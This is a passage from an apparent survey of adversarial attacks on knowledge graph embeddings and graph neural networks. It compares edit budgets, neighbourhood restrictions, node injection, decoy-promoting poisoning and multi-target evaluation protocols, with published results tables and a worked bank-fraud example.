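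TransE was the exception, because none of the chosen additions was more effective than random additions near the target, which left it at 0.76. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the chosen triples preserved the hierarchies on which TransE relies. Deleting the link from a part to its parent breaks a hierarchy, but adding a second parent does not. This result comes from only 15 targets.

### Edits that a check near the target would miss

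The drawback of a local rule is that it excludes edits an operator is unlikely to check. Zhang and colleagues argue that an operator verifying a prediction about Sam and Joe can, at best, check the facts about those two. A false fact about Account 1 would escape that check. Even if the operator found it, they couldn't tell which prediction it was meant to change.

Widening a check quickly increases the number of triples to read. If every entity in FB15k-237 had the average of 38 triples, checking Sam would mean reading 38. Including the triples of Sam's neighbours would add about 1,400, and going one step further would add about 52,000 more, nearly a fifth of the graph.

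Zhang and colleagues tested whether indirect edits work by attacking 100 random test triples in each of two graphs, WN18 and FB15K, the older versions of WN18RR and FB15k-237. All proxy entities were one hop from the target's subject. The table gives the MRR on WN18 for TransE, its variant TransR, and RESCAL, an older model that DistMult simplifies. Edit counts are per target.

| Model | No attack | 1 direct deletion | 5 indirect deletions | 6 direct additions | 20 indirect additions |
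|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| TransR | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

One direct deletion lowered TransE's MRR by 0.28, while five indirect deletions lowered it by 0.04, so the direct attack was about 35 times as effective per edit. On the denser FB15K, four direct deletions lowered TransE's MRR from 0.26 to 0.19, and twenty indirect deletions lowered it to 0.22.

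The indirect effects are small enough to be mistaken for noise. When Zhang and colleagues made five random indirect deletions per target on WN18, TransE's MRR rose from 0.39 to 0.44, a larger change than the chosen indirect deletions caused. But in all six combinations of graph and model, MRR was lower after the chosen deletions than on the clean graph or after random deletions, so the effect is probably real.

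Because of these starting values, the results also can't be compared directly with those of Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose targets start at 1.00. The fall of 0.28 from 0.39 and the fall of 0.75 from 1.00 were measured on different targets and graphs, with different permitted edits.

### How influence fades along a path

A simplified version of TransE shows why indirect edits are weak. Suppose Sam is the subject of n facts, and training may move only Sam's vector s to minimise the sum of the squared distances ‖s + r − o‖². Each fact pulls s towards the point o − r, and the best position is the average of these n points. If one neighbour's vector moves by δ, Sam's vector moves by only δ/n. Over a longer path, the divisions multiply:

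shift of Sam's vector = δ / (n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ)

where n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of facts for the entities that pass the shift along, including Sam. If each has 4 facts, a shift that passes through two entities shrinks to 1/16 of its size. With 38 facts each, it shrinks to about 1/1,400. A single shop account with thousands of payments could block the path almost completely.

Zhang and colleagues account for this dilution in their attack. They score each indirect edit by its effect on the proxy, then subtract a penalty that grows with the average and the maximum number of facts per entity along the path. Their experiments provide little evidence on whether the penalty works, because the proxies are one hop away and the shift passes through only the target's subject, which is the same for every path.

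The same averaging explains why sparse graphs are more vulnerable to direct deletions. Removing one of n facts moves Sam's vector by 1/(n − 1) of the distance between the average and the point that best fits the deleted fact. That is 1/3 of the distance with 4 facts and 1/37 with 38. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise attribute the weaker attacks on FB15k-237 to its larger neighbourhoods, where a group of triples may support each prediction.

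The damage from an edit depends on more than the graph's sparsity. YAGO3-10 has about 18 facts per entity and WN18 about 7, yet the additions that Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose did more relative damage on YAGO3-10, where they lowered DistMult's Hits@1 from 37% to 27%, than on WN18, where they lowered it from 93% to 78%. The number of facts affects how far an edit moves a vector, but whether the prediction changes also depends on how far the vector has to move before another answer outranks the correct one.

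An edit far from the target can sometimes do more damage than any local edit. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* gives the example of a model that predicts (Paris, city_in, Europe) from a chain of facts linking Paris to Île-de-France, Île-de-France to France, and France to Europe. The middle fact includes neither Paris nor Europe, so an attacker restricted to local edits can't delete it. This restriction doesn't matter if there is only one chain, because deleting the fact at either end also breaks it. But if several chains left Paris, merged into one fact in the middle and separated again before reaching Europe, deleting that fact would break them all, which no single local deletion could do.

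For most embedding models, the same paper suggests the connected part of the graph around the target's subject as a reasonable outer limit for the search. An edit in an unconnected part could affect the target only through shared parameters such as the relation vectors, which are hard to change with a few edits. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Freebase has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types, so each relation's vector typically depends on a very large number of facts.

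### Direct and influencer attacks on graph neural networks

For graph neural networks, Zügner and colleagues limit edits according to which nodes the attacker controls. The attacker may change the features of these nodes and any link with at least one end among them. The attacker controls only the target in a direct attack and only other nodes in an influencer attack. Taken literally, this definition lets the attacker in an influencer attack add or remove links between the controlled nodes and the target, so an evaluation should specify whether that is allowed.

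In the experiments, the influencers were five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood, and the budget was the target's number of links plus two. A GCN was trained on each edited graph, and the table gives the share of targets it still classified correctly. The random attack added links from the target to random nodes of other classes.

| Graph | Links per node | No attack | Direct Nettack | Random links at the target | Influencer Nettack |
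|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3.6 | 88% | 2% | 60% | 62% |
| Cora | 5.7 | 90% | 1% | 61% | 67% |
| PolBlogs | 27 | 93% | 6% | 36% | 86% |

On all three graphs, random links at the target did more damage than optimised edits at its neighbours. The influencer attack was weakest on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with many links per node. This fits the dilution argument, though three graphs are too few to separate the effect of the number of links from the effects of other differences between the graphs.

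Under evasion, a single edit that lies wholly outside the target's two-hop neighbourhood cannot change a two-layer GCN's prediction for the target, so an evaluator can leave such edits out of the search. With several edits, each new link can bring more nodes within two hops of the target, so the search has to update the list of useful edits as it goes.

In a poisoning attack, edits outside the target's two-hop area can also affect its prediction, because they change how the model is trained. Nettack cannot find these edits because it trains its surrogate once on the clean graph and keeps the weights fixed while scoring candidates, which gives every edit outside that area a score of zero. The victim retrains only after Nettack has chosen its edits, so the poisoning results in the table show how well edits chosen for a fixed model work after retraining. Measuring the damage from distant poisoning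 would require an attack that also estimates how each edit changes the training.

### Attacks from a single node

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tested how much an attacker can do with one node. The attacker changes a few of that node's features after a two-layer GCN has been trained. On Cora and CiteSeer, the limit is 1% of the features, or about 14 words for a paper in Cora. The table gives the model's accuracy for different choices of attacker node.

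| Attacker node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Random, within reach but not a neighbour | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Random, anywhere within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Chosen with the model's gradients | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| The neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
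| The target itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

Finkelshtein and colleagues report in their introduction that accuracy falls by 7 percentage points when the attacker node is picked at random from those within reach of the target, and by 35 when the attacker chooses the node. Averaged over the four graphs in their table, the falls are 9 and 23 points. The 35-point figure is for Twitter alone, where the result also varied by about 10 points between runs.

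Choosing the neighbour with the fewest links requires no access to the model, and it beat the choice based on gradients on three of the four graphs. This may be because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. An account with 45 links has d = 46, counting its link to itself, so in one layer its own features have a weight of 1/46. A neighbour with no other links has d = 2 and a weight of 1/√(46 × 2), or about 1/10. Accounts in the Twitter graph have 46 links on average, which may help explain why editing a well-chosen neighbour did more damage there than editing the target itself, though the second layer complicates the comparison. A rule that allowed edits only at the target would have excluded these more damaging edits.

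Finkelshtein and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds or deletes one link. When the attacker node was chosen at random, accuracy on Cora was 70.5%. When the attacker could choose a link anywhere in the graph, accuracy fell to 29.7%. That choice included links at the target, so the drop doesn't show that changing distant links is effective.

Their comparison with Nettack has the same problem as comparisons between neighbourhood rules. They rate their one-link attack on CiteSeer as stronger than Nettack's influencer attack because it leaves 48% of predictions correct instead of 62%. But their model started at 68.5% on the whole test set, under evasion, while Nettack's victim model started at 88% on selected targets, under poisoning. Accuracy fell by 20 points under their attack and 26 under Nettack's, so by this measure Nettack's is stronger.

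### When to restrict the search

A restriction on edits belongs in the threat model if something in the real system enforces it. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, give the example of a water plant whose operators guard the most important sensors and whose physical layout determines how the sensors relate. An attacker therefore cannot change the target's readings or the graph, but can compromise up to five other sensors and alter each one's readings by at most a tenth of its normal range.

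Their attack, BETA, uses a surrogate model to find the sensors that most affect the target's prediction, then uses gradients to choose the false readings. On data from a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators, it lowered one detector's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.38. Across three datasets, two detectors' scores fell by an average of 50 and 36 percentage points. Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting the target is "entirely ineffective" if its surroundings remain unsecured. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because none of their baselines attacks the target itself, so the benefit of protecting it is unknown.

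In most systems, an attacker can make only edits that involve something it controls, and it may not control the target. If Sam's ring wants to hide its own alliances, it does control the target, since its members can change facts about themselves. If it wants the bank to suspect an honest rival, it can send the rival money but cannot change the rival's other payments. An evaluator can handle both cases by listing the entities the attacker controls and permitting only edits that involve at least one of them, an adaptation of the definition that Zügner and colleagues use for graph neural networks.

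In an openly edited knowledge graph, an attacker can edit facts far from the target, so limiting the search to facts near the target mainly saves computation. The evaluator should then test this limit on a sample of targets by running a wider search, with the same budget, that also considers facts about each target's neighbours, and retraining the model with the edits that search selects. If the wider search rarely does more harm than the local one, the local search is probably good enough for the remaining targets.

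If the operator checks all facts about important entities before training, direct edits would fail, and the relevant test is an indirect attack with a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues achieved only small effects even with five to twenty indirect deletions per target, so such checks may be a useful defence even though they leave most of the graph unchecked.

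## Setting the number and kind of edits

Besides where an attacker may edit the graph, a threat model needs to specify how many edits are allowed and what kinds. Many evaluations of graph neural networks set a single global budget, usually a percentage of all links, and let the attacker make the edits anywhere. If the bank's graph has a million links, a 1% budget allows 10,000 edits, and the attacker may use all of them on Account 1.

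### What a global budget allows

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a 5% budget on the citation graph Cora-ML allows 798 edits, although the average paper has 5.68 links and most have fewer than three. Replacing both links of a two-link paper takes four edits, so this budget could give about 200 such papers entirely new neighbours.

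The figure of 798 seems to count every link twice, once from each end. With about 2,800 papers and 5.68 links per paper, the graph has roughly 8,000 links, and 5% of those is 400. That is still 70 times the average paper's number of links, and attacks do concentrate their edits on individual nodes. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN with PR-BCD, a gradient attack with only a global budget, most of the nodes whose predicted class changed had received more edits than they had links.

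A budget given as a percentage is also unclear unless the paper says what it is a percentage of. In their main experiments, Gosch and colleagues use the links of the target nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph. A 25% budget on Cora-ML is then about 200 edits, half of what a budget of 5% of all links in the graph would allow.

### Local budgets for a node with 2 links and a node with 50

A local budget limits the edits at each node. An attack that respects both kinds of budget has to satisfy

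edits in the whole graph ≤ Δ

edits at node i ≤ Δᵢ, for every node i

Changing a link uses one edit from the global budget Δ and one from the local budget of the node at each end. Work on certificates already combines both budgets. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) includes them in its definition of robustness, and *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) tests pairs of global and local budgets from (1, 1) to (5, 5). The pair (5, 1), for example, allows five edits in total but only one at any node.

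The table applies five possible rules to a node with 2 links and a node with 50. The last two columns give the share of the node's links that are false if the attacker only adds links.

| Rule | Budget, 2 links | Budget, 50 links | False share, 2 links | False share, 50 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global budget of 400 only | 400 | 400 | 99.5% | 89% |
| Five edits at every node | 5 | 5 | 71% | 9% |
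| Half the node's links, rounded down | 1 | 25 | 33% | 33% |
| As many edits as links | 2 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| As many edits as links, plus two | 4 | 52 | 67% | 51% |

On most graphs, Gosch and colleagues allow half as many edits as the target has links. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) allows as many edits as the target has links and describes this as a common choice. For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues allow two more edits than the target has links, so the attacker can delete every true link and still add two false ones.

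A fixed budget of edits does the most damage to nodes with few links. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues grouped the test nodes of a large academic graph by number of links. An attack that injects nodes lowered the accuracy of one network, GAT, by 17 percentage points on the group with the fewest links and by less than 1 point on the group with the most.

Budgets proportional to a node's links avoid this imbalance, but rounding can create another. If the budget is half the node's links, rounded down, the attacker cannot edit the links of a node that has only one. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so their local budget is 0 or 1. The attacker can still affect them through their neighbours, but part of the measured robustness comes from the rule, not the model. Evaluators who use this rule should report nodes with a budget of zero separately.

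### LR-BCD and what adversarial training learned

Respecting a local budget is simple when an attack has one target. Gosch and colleagues designed LR-BCD to attack many nodes at once under both a local and a global budget, which they say no earlier attack could do. It builds on PR-BCD, which gives each possible link change a weight between 0 and 1. In each round, PR-BCD considers a random block of changes, uses gradients to raise the weights of the more damaging ones, and shrinks the weights to fit the global budget. After the last round, it converts the weights into whole edits.

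LR-BCD instead fits the weights to the budgets by sorting the possible edits by weight and working down the list. It accepts an edit only if the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes have room. Suppose linking Account 1 to Joe has weight 0.9, linking Account 1 to Mia has 0.8, and linking Account 2 to Ann has 0.5. With a global budget of two and no local limits, the attack links Account 1 to both Joe and Mia. If every node also has a local budget of one, it links Account 1 to Joe, skips Mia, and links Account 2 to Ann.

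Gosch and colleagues used both attacks for adversarial training, generating new edits as the model trained. Their main model, GPRGNN, learns how much weight to give information from each distance, from the node itself up to ten hops away. On a small social network, the model trained against PR-BCD almost ignored the links, which made it hard to fool with false links but also meant it gained little from true ones. The model trained against LR-BCD still used the links.

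The effect on accuracy is smaller. This table shows results on Citeseer with an attack budget of 25% of the target nodes' links.

| Model | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN, trained against PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

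Against each attack, the model trained on that attack does best. Training without local limits lowers accuracy by about 1 point on the clean graph, which is within the margin of error, and by at most 2.5 points on any of the seven graphs in the comparison. The models' learned weights are therefore stronger evidence against training with purely global budgets than their accuracy is.

### Edits that change the true class

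Attack studies count a changed prediction as an error because they assume that the target's true class has stayed the same. People can check this for an image by looking at it, but they can't easily see whether a paper with three new citations still belongs to its old field. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on synthetic graphs, whose features and links come from a known random process.

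Each training graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes share a link with a probability of 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. Gosch and colleagues chose these values to resemble Cora. A typical node has about three links within its class and one outside it. Because the researchers know how the graphs are generated, they can calculate which class is most probable given a node's features and links, and they treat that class as the true one.

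Very few edits can change a node's most probable class. A link to a node in class A is 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the target belongs to A as if it belongs to B. Ignoring features, a target with three links to A and one to B has odds of about 4.2² = 17.6 to 1 in favour of A. Adding two links to nodes in B makes the odds even, and a third makes B more probable, so the attacker needs fewer edits than the target's original four links.

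The next table shows the share of test nodes whose most probable class changed when Gosch and colleagues used the whole budget on links to nodes in the other class. The columns differ in how well the features alone predict the class.

| Budget per node | Features alone 68% accurate | 83% accurate | 93% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edit | 9% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 edits | 47% | 29% | 14% | 2% |
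| As many as links | 55% | 40% | 22% | 3% |
| As many as links, plus two | 99% | 81% | 52% | 9% |

A model that withstands every attack within these budgets will therefore sometimes give the wrong answer. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. In one setting with weak features, it made up 30% of a GCN's measured robustness against an attack that links the target to similar nodes of the other class, and 11% against Nettack. Under a strong attack, the models ranked in the same order whether or not the measure allowed for changes of class, but under a weak attack the ranking could change considerably.

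The evidence for real graphs is indirect, because nobody knows the process that generated them. On Cora-ML, the typical paper with one link kept its predicted class even after an attack added more than ten links, though the attack was deliberately weak. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust.

A fraudulent account's true class is still "fraudulent" however many honest customers it pays. If enough payments make the account look legitimate, the classifier's error costs the bank money, and an evaluation of the bank's risk should count it. But even the best classifier for unattacked data would make the same error, so the error does not show that the bank chose a poor model. To assess both the risk and the model, an evaluator can record the smallest number of edits that changes each target's predicted class, relative to the target's number of links,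 instead of reporting one success rate at a large edit budget.

*AHSG* (2024) responds to the argument with an attack designed to preserve each node's main meaning. It checks this on synthetic graphs by counting the nodes that the best possible classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. That classifier correctly labels 92.4% of the nodes in the clean graphs, so the check is good but imperfect. Because the check requires knowing how the graph was generated, it cannot confirm that edits to a real citation graph preserve the papers' classes.

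Other studies try to keep edits unnoticeable by preserving a property of the graph. Zügner and colleagues require Nettack to preserve the distribution of links per node, and allow it to add a feature to a node only if that feature tends to occur with the node's existing ones. But swapping the endpoints of randomly chosen pairs of links can rewire the whole graph without changing any node's number of links. Mujkanovic and colleagues also consider the relation between this distribution and the nodes' classes unclear, and they limit only the number of edits.

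*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) raises the more basic objection that, under poisoning, a defender who has the original graph can train on it, while one who doesn't has nothing to compare the edited graph with. A test for suspicious edits belongs in the threat model if the defender could run it on the data they receive.

### Adding facts compared with deleting them

Studies of knowledge graph embeddings often allow only one or two edits per target, so the choice between adding and deleting matters more than the exact budget. On FB15k-237, an attacker has millions of possible additions around each target entity but at most thousands of possible deletions. Having more options does not make additions stronger in practice, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' results for one edit per target show. The table gives the MRR after the most damaging of their chosen edits, including those from earlier attacks,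 and in brackets the MRR after a random edit near the target. All targets start at 1.00.

| Model | WN18RR, deletion | WN18RR, addition | FB15k-237, deletion | FB15k-237, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.25 (0.87) | 0.89 (0.99) | 0.56 (0.66) | 0.61 (0.65) |
| ComplEx | 0.28 (0.85) | 0.86 (0.97) | 0.56 (0.65) | 0.63 (0.69) |
| ConvE | 0.17 (0.82) | 0.88 (0.99) | 0.53 (0.62) | 0.58 (0.61) |
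| TransE | 0.54 (0.82) | 0.77 (0.76) | 0.62 (0.71) | 0.71 (0.74) |

Deletions do far more harm than additions on WN18RR, probably because removing one of a target's few neighbouring triples can take away most of the support for a prediction, while adding a false triple removes none of it. On FB15k-237 the difference is much smaller, and the chosen additions do only slightly more harm than random ones.

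The additions may also be weak because the search for them was limited. Bhardwaj and colleagues only alter the most influential existing triple, so they could miss much better options among the millions of candidates.

### Promoting a decoy

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, found stronger additions by promoting a wrong answer instead of trying to weaken the right one. To lower Joe's rank as an answer to (Sam, allied_with, ?), the attacker picks a decoy, such as Ann, and adds facts from which the model will infer that Sam is allied with Ann. Adding (Sam, allied_with, Ann) itself would achieve nothing in the evaluation, because filtering removes known facts from the ranking. The attacker instead uses one of three patterns:

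- Symmetry: add (Ann, allied_with, Sam).
- Inversion: add (Ann, r, Sam), where r is a relation that the model treats as the reverse of allied_with.
- Composition: add two facts that lead from Sam to Ann through a third entity, such as (Sam, works_for, Mia) and (Mia, partner_of, Ann).

The attacker uses the learned vectors to find suitable relations. In TransE, the vectors of a relation and its reverse should add up to roughly zero, so the reverse of a relation with vector (2, −1) should have a vector near (−2, 1). For composition, the vectors of the two composed relations should add up to the vector of allied_with. DistMult and similar models use multiplication instead of addition.

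Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways to choose the decoy. They picked the entity for which the model least follows the pattern, the entity ranked just below the correct answer, or the entity whose vector points furthest away from the correct answer's. The attacker uses one decoy for the target's subject and one for its object, and so adds two facts under symmetry or inversion and four under composition.

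The targets are all the test triples that the model ranked in the top ten, so most models start below an MRR of 1.00. The table gives the lowest MRR for each pattern.

| Model | WN18RR: no attack | Random edits nearby | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition | FB15k-237: no attack | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
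| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Symmetry was the most effective pattern for every model on both graphs. It works on DistMult because the model always gives a triple and its reverse the same score. Training on (Ann, allied_with, Sam) therefore raises the decoy's score as much as adding the decoy would, but the filter doesn't catch the reversed triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their attacks beat all earlier ones, though for TransE on WN18RR symmetry only tied with the attack of Zhang and colleagues at 0.24.

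The inversion attack had few patterns to exploit because both graphs leave out inverse relations. On the older WN18, which keeps them, it was the strongest attack against ComplEx. The composition attack backfired on TransE, raising the targets' MRR from 0.36 to 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that it also improved the decoys' ranks, and suggest that adding composition patterns helps TransE with all triples.

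The symmetry attack lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR by 0.33, three times the fall from the earlier additions, but it used two edits per target instead of one, and the targets were different. An evaluation of a graph that outsiders can only add to should therefore include this attack and apply any checks the operator runs on new facts. For example, to attack a prediction about who holds an account, the symmetry attack would add a triple in which an account holds a person, and a simple check of entity types would reject it.

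### Injecting nodes instead of rewiring links

Zheng and colleagues consider node injection a more realistic attack on graph neural networks than changing existing links or features, because changing a node requires access to it, while almost anyone can create a new one. Their benchmark limits rewiring to a share of all links. For injection, it limits the number of new nodes, the number of links each can have, and the range of their feature values.

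The argument holds for deleting a payment between two strangers, but less well for adding links. Sam can send money from an existing account more easily than open a new one, which may require an identity check. An attacker who controls some accounts could realistically make both kinds of addition, and a budget could weight them differently.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proved for a simplified network without defences that the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best rewiring attack, with an equal or smaller budget. Wherever a rewiring attack adds a link between two nodes, an attacker using injection can place a new node between them, choose its features to have the same effect, and then adjust those features to do more damage. But this comparison counts one new node as one changed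 link, although the node brings two links and a full set of features.

The attacker's freedom to choose an injected node's features also makes the node stand out. In many graphs, links tend to join similar nodes, a pattern called homophily. Chen and colleagues showed that each step of a standard gradient attack makes the injected node less similar to its target. A similarity-based defence such as GNNGuard can then remove most of the false links. They also proved that, under certain conditions, such a defence makes injection no more harmful than the rewiring attack it imitates.

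A method called HAO changes the injection attack to reward similarity between an injected node and its neighbours. In tests with 38 defended models on six benchmarks, injection with HAO got past the similarity filters and outperformed earlier injection attacks. Injected nodes therefore don't have to stand out, although some attacks produce nodes that do. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) avoids the problem differently, by attaching real users from other graphs to fake-news graphs. No attacked graph was less homophilous than the training graphs, so a simple similarity threshold would not have caught the additions.

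Later work has mostly tried to make injected nodes harder to spot. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) found that HAO works less well when features are discrete, such as the presence or absence of a word. Its attack preserves homophily for both discrete and continuous features, but combining this with strong results against undefended models remains difficult. According to *JANUS* (2025), earlier attacks imitate only the structure around the target, so its attack also matches patterns in the whole graph. It reports more damage and better concealment than earlier methods.

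Other recent studies focus on damaging attacks with small budgets. *PEANUT* (2026) needs the victim's node embeddings but no surrogate model, and its attacks usually get stronger as the link budget increases. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* lets the attacker add only one node, with one link to the target. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN misclassified.

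| Graph | No attack | Random new node | Chosen new node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 21.5% | 22.8% | 58.9% |
| PubMed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 88.8% |

With larger budgets the rate rises and then levels off, so the first few edits do most of the harm. On PubMed, even adding a random node with one link raised the error rate by 39 percentage points. This suggests the injected features were unlike those of real papers, since one ordinary citation should not do so much harm. The attack also trains on a measure of how much the target differs from its original neighbours, and none of the four victim models filters links by similarity.

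These results show that one unrestricted node can fool an undefended model, but not whether a realistic one could. To test this, an evaluator can limit the injected node's features to combinations that a real new node could have, and run the attack against a model with a similarity filter as well as the undefended one.

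## Choosing edits for several targets together

The budgets and neighbourhoods described so far mostly apply to one target at a time. Sam's ring, however, has thirty alliances to hide, and the bank trains its model on a single graph. An evaluation with several targets therefore has to specify whether each target gets its own edited copy of the graph, and whether the attacker plans the edits for each target separately or for all of them together.

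### Three protocols that papers blur

Some evaluators attack one target, record the result, and restore the original graph before attacking the next. Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack this way, training a GCN on each edited graph. Their results apply to a fraudster who cares about one account and is the only person attacking the bank.

Other evaluators choose the edits for each target as if it were the only one, then insert all the edits into the same graph. Zhang and colleagues say they did this with their 100 targets. This saves a lot of computation, because a poisoning attack that used a fresh copy of the graph for each target would require training 100 models. It also models a plausible situation in which many fraudsters attack the same bank without coordinating.

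When the edits for all targets are merged into one graph, a small budget per target can add up to a large total. Zhang and colleagues consider their direct attacks, with one to eight edits per target, small enough to go unnoticed. But with 100 targets, eight additions per target put 800 false facts into the graph, and their indirect attack on FB15K, with 60 additions per target, puts in 6,000.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also appear to have merged their edits into one graph. They describe editing the original dataset and training a new model on the result. In their appendix, they mention two poisoned datasets and two new models for an earlier attack that they ran with two settings. Using a fresh copy of the graph for each target would have required up to 200 of each. Their budget of one deletion per target therefore probably means up to 100 deletions in one graph, or about 0.1% of the triples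 in WN18RR.

The deletions for one target probably had little effect on the others in that graph, since random deletions across the whole graph barely affected DistMult. On FB15k-237, random deletions did much more damage, so it is harder to tell how much the deletions for one target affected the others.

In a joint attack, the attacker chooses one set of edits for all the targets under a shared budget. Attacks on a whole graph are joint, and so are attacks on chosen groups of targets, such as MonTi against fraud detectors and GRAGPoison against question-answering systems. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) uses "joint" differently, to mean that poisoning edits are planned to suit a later evasion attack.

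### An example with three accounts

Suppose the ring wants the bank's model to misclassify three accounts, each with a margin of 1. An account counts as flipped once its margin reaches 0. Each account has a private edit that lowers only that account's margin, by 1.0. Two shared edits, perhaps changes to a shop that all three accounts pay, each lower all three margins by 0.6.

An attacker who plans for one account at a time chooses the private edit, because a single shared edit doesn't flip the account. With two edits in total, this attacker flips two accounts. An attacker who plans for all three together makes both shared edits, which lower every margin by 1.2 and flip all three accounts.

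A joint attacker can still miss the best pair of edits. An attacker who picks one edit at a time and counts flipped accounts will pass over the shared edits, because the first one flips nothing. Adding up the falls in margin works better here, since a shared edit scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and a private one scores 1.0. But if the shared edits lowered each margin by only 0.4, they would still score higher, at 1.2, even though making both would flip none of the three accounts and leave each with a margin of 0.2.

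Edits can also interfere with one another. Suppose the private edit for Account 1 raises Account 2's margin by 0.5. If the attacker makes the private edits for both accounts in the same graph, Account 2's margin is 1 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so its prediction does not flip. The table shows how many of the three accounts' predictions flip under each protocol.

| Protocol | Edits in each graph | Flipped without interference | Flipped with interference |
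|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies, one edit per target | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate choice, merged, one edit per target | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate choice, merged, two edits in total | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Joint choice, two edits in total | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In a knowledge graph, an edit that hides one target fact can easily make another look more plausible. The symmetry attack hides Sam's alliance with Joe by adding (Ann, allied_with, Sam). The same edit makes Sam's alliance with Ann look more plausible, which is a problem if the ring wants to hide that alliance too.

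### What can be proved about the protocols

Let B be the total budget, P(G) the set of graphs that an attacker can reach with up to B permitted edits, and T the set of targets. Write N(G′) for the number of targets that fail in an edited graph G′. If the separately chosen edits number no more than B and are all permitted, then

N(merged graph) ≤ max N(G′) ≤ Σ max [t fails in G′], summing over the targets t in T

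where each maximum is over P(G), and the bracket is 1 if target t fails and 0 otherwise. The first inequality is the inclusion argument again, because the merged graph is one of the graphs that a joint attacker could choose. The second holds because an attacker with fresh copies can pick the best graph for each target, while a joint attacker has to pick one graph for all of them.

The second inequality requires each fresh copy to get the whole budget B. In the example, one edit per fresh copy gives a success rate of 100%, but no single graph with one edit loses more than one account. Taking the 100% as the damage that one edit can do to the bank's graph would overestimate that damage threefold.

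Testing with small budgets on fresh copies can also underestimate what an attacker could do. If the private edits did not exist, one edit per copy would flip no accounts, and the success rate would be 0%. But an attacker who pooled the three edits could make both shared edits in one graph and flip every account.

As with white-box and black-box attacks, the proof covers only the best possible choices of edits, and a real joint search may find worse ones. An evaluator can guarantee the first inequality in practice by including the merged graph among the candidates for the joint attack and keeping the candidate that does the most damage.

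### Pooled targets and the neighbourhood rule

A neighbourhood rule makes the comparison harder because the permitted edits depend on the targets. If each of 100 targets in WN18RR has nine neighbouring triples and none of the neighbourhoods overlap, an attacker working on one target can choose from nine deletions, while an attacker working on all 100 jointly can choose from 900. The joint attacker may delete a triple near one target to harm another, which would break the rule if the second were the only target. Unless there is also a local budget, the joint attacker could delete all nine triples around one hard-to-attack target and leave eight other targets' neighbourhoods unchanged.

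A joint attack may therefore do better because it has more places to edit, even if planning for all the targets together doesn't help. The joint attacker can still choose the merged graph, so the first inequality still holds. The second can fail because a fresh copy that permits edits only near its own target excludes some edits the joint attacker can make.

An evaluator can distinguish the two advantages by running the separate attack twice with the same total budget, first limiting the edits for each target to its own neighbourhood, then allowing them anywhere in the pooled neighbourhood. The difference between these runs measures the value of the extra places to edit, and the remaining gap to the joint attack measures the value of joint planning. This comparison is unnecessary if the threat model instead lists the entities that the attacker controls, because that list doesn't change with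 the number of targets.

### How global attacks waste their budget

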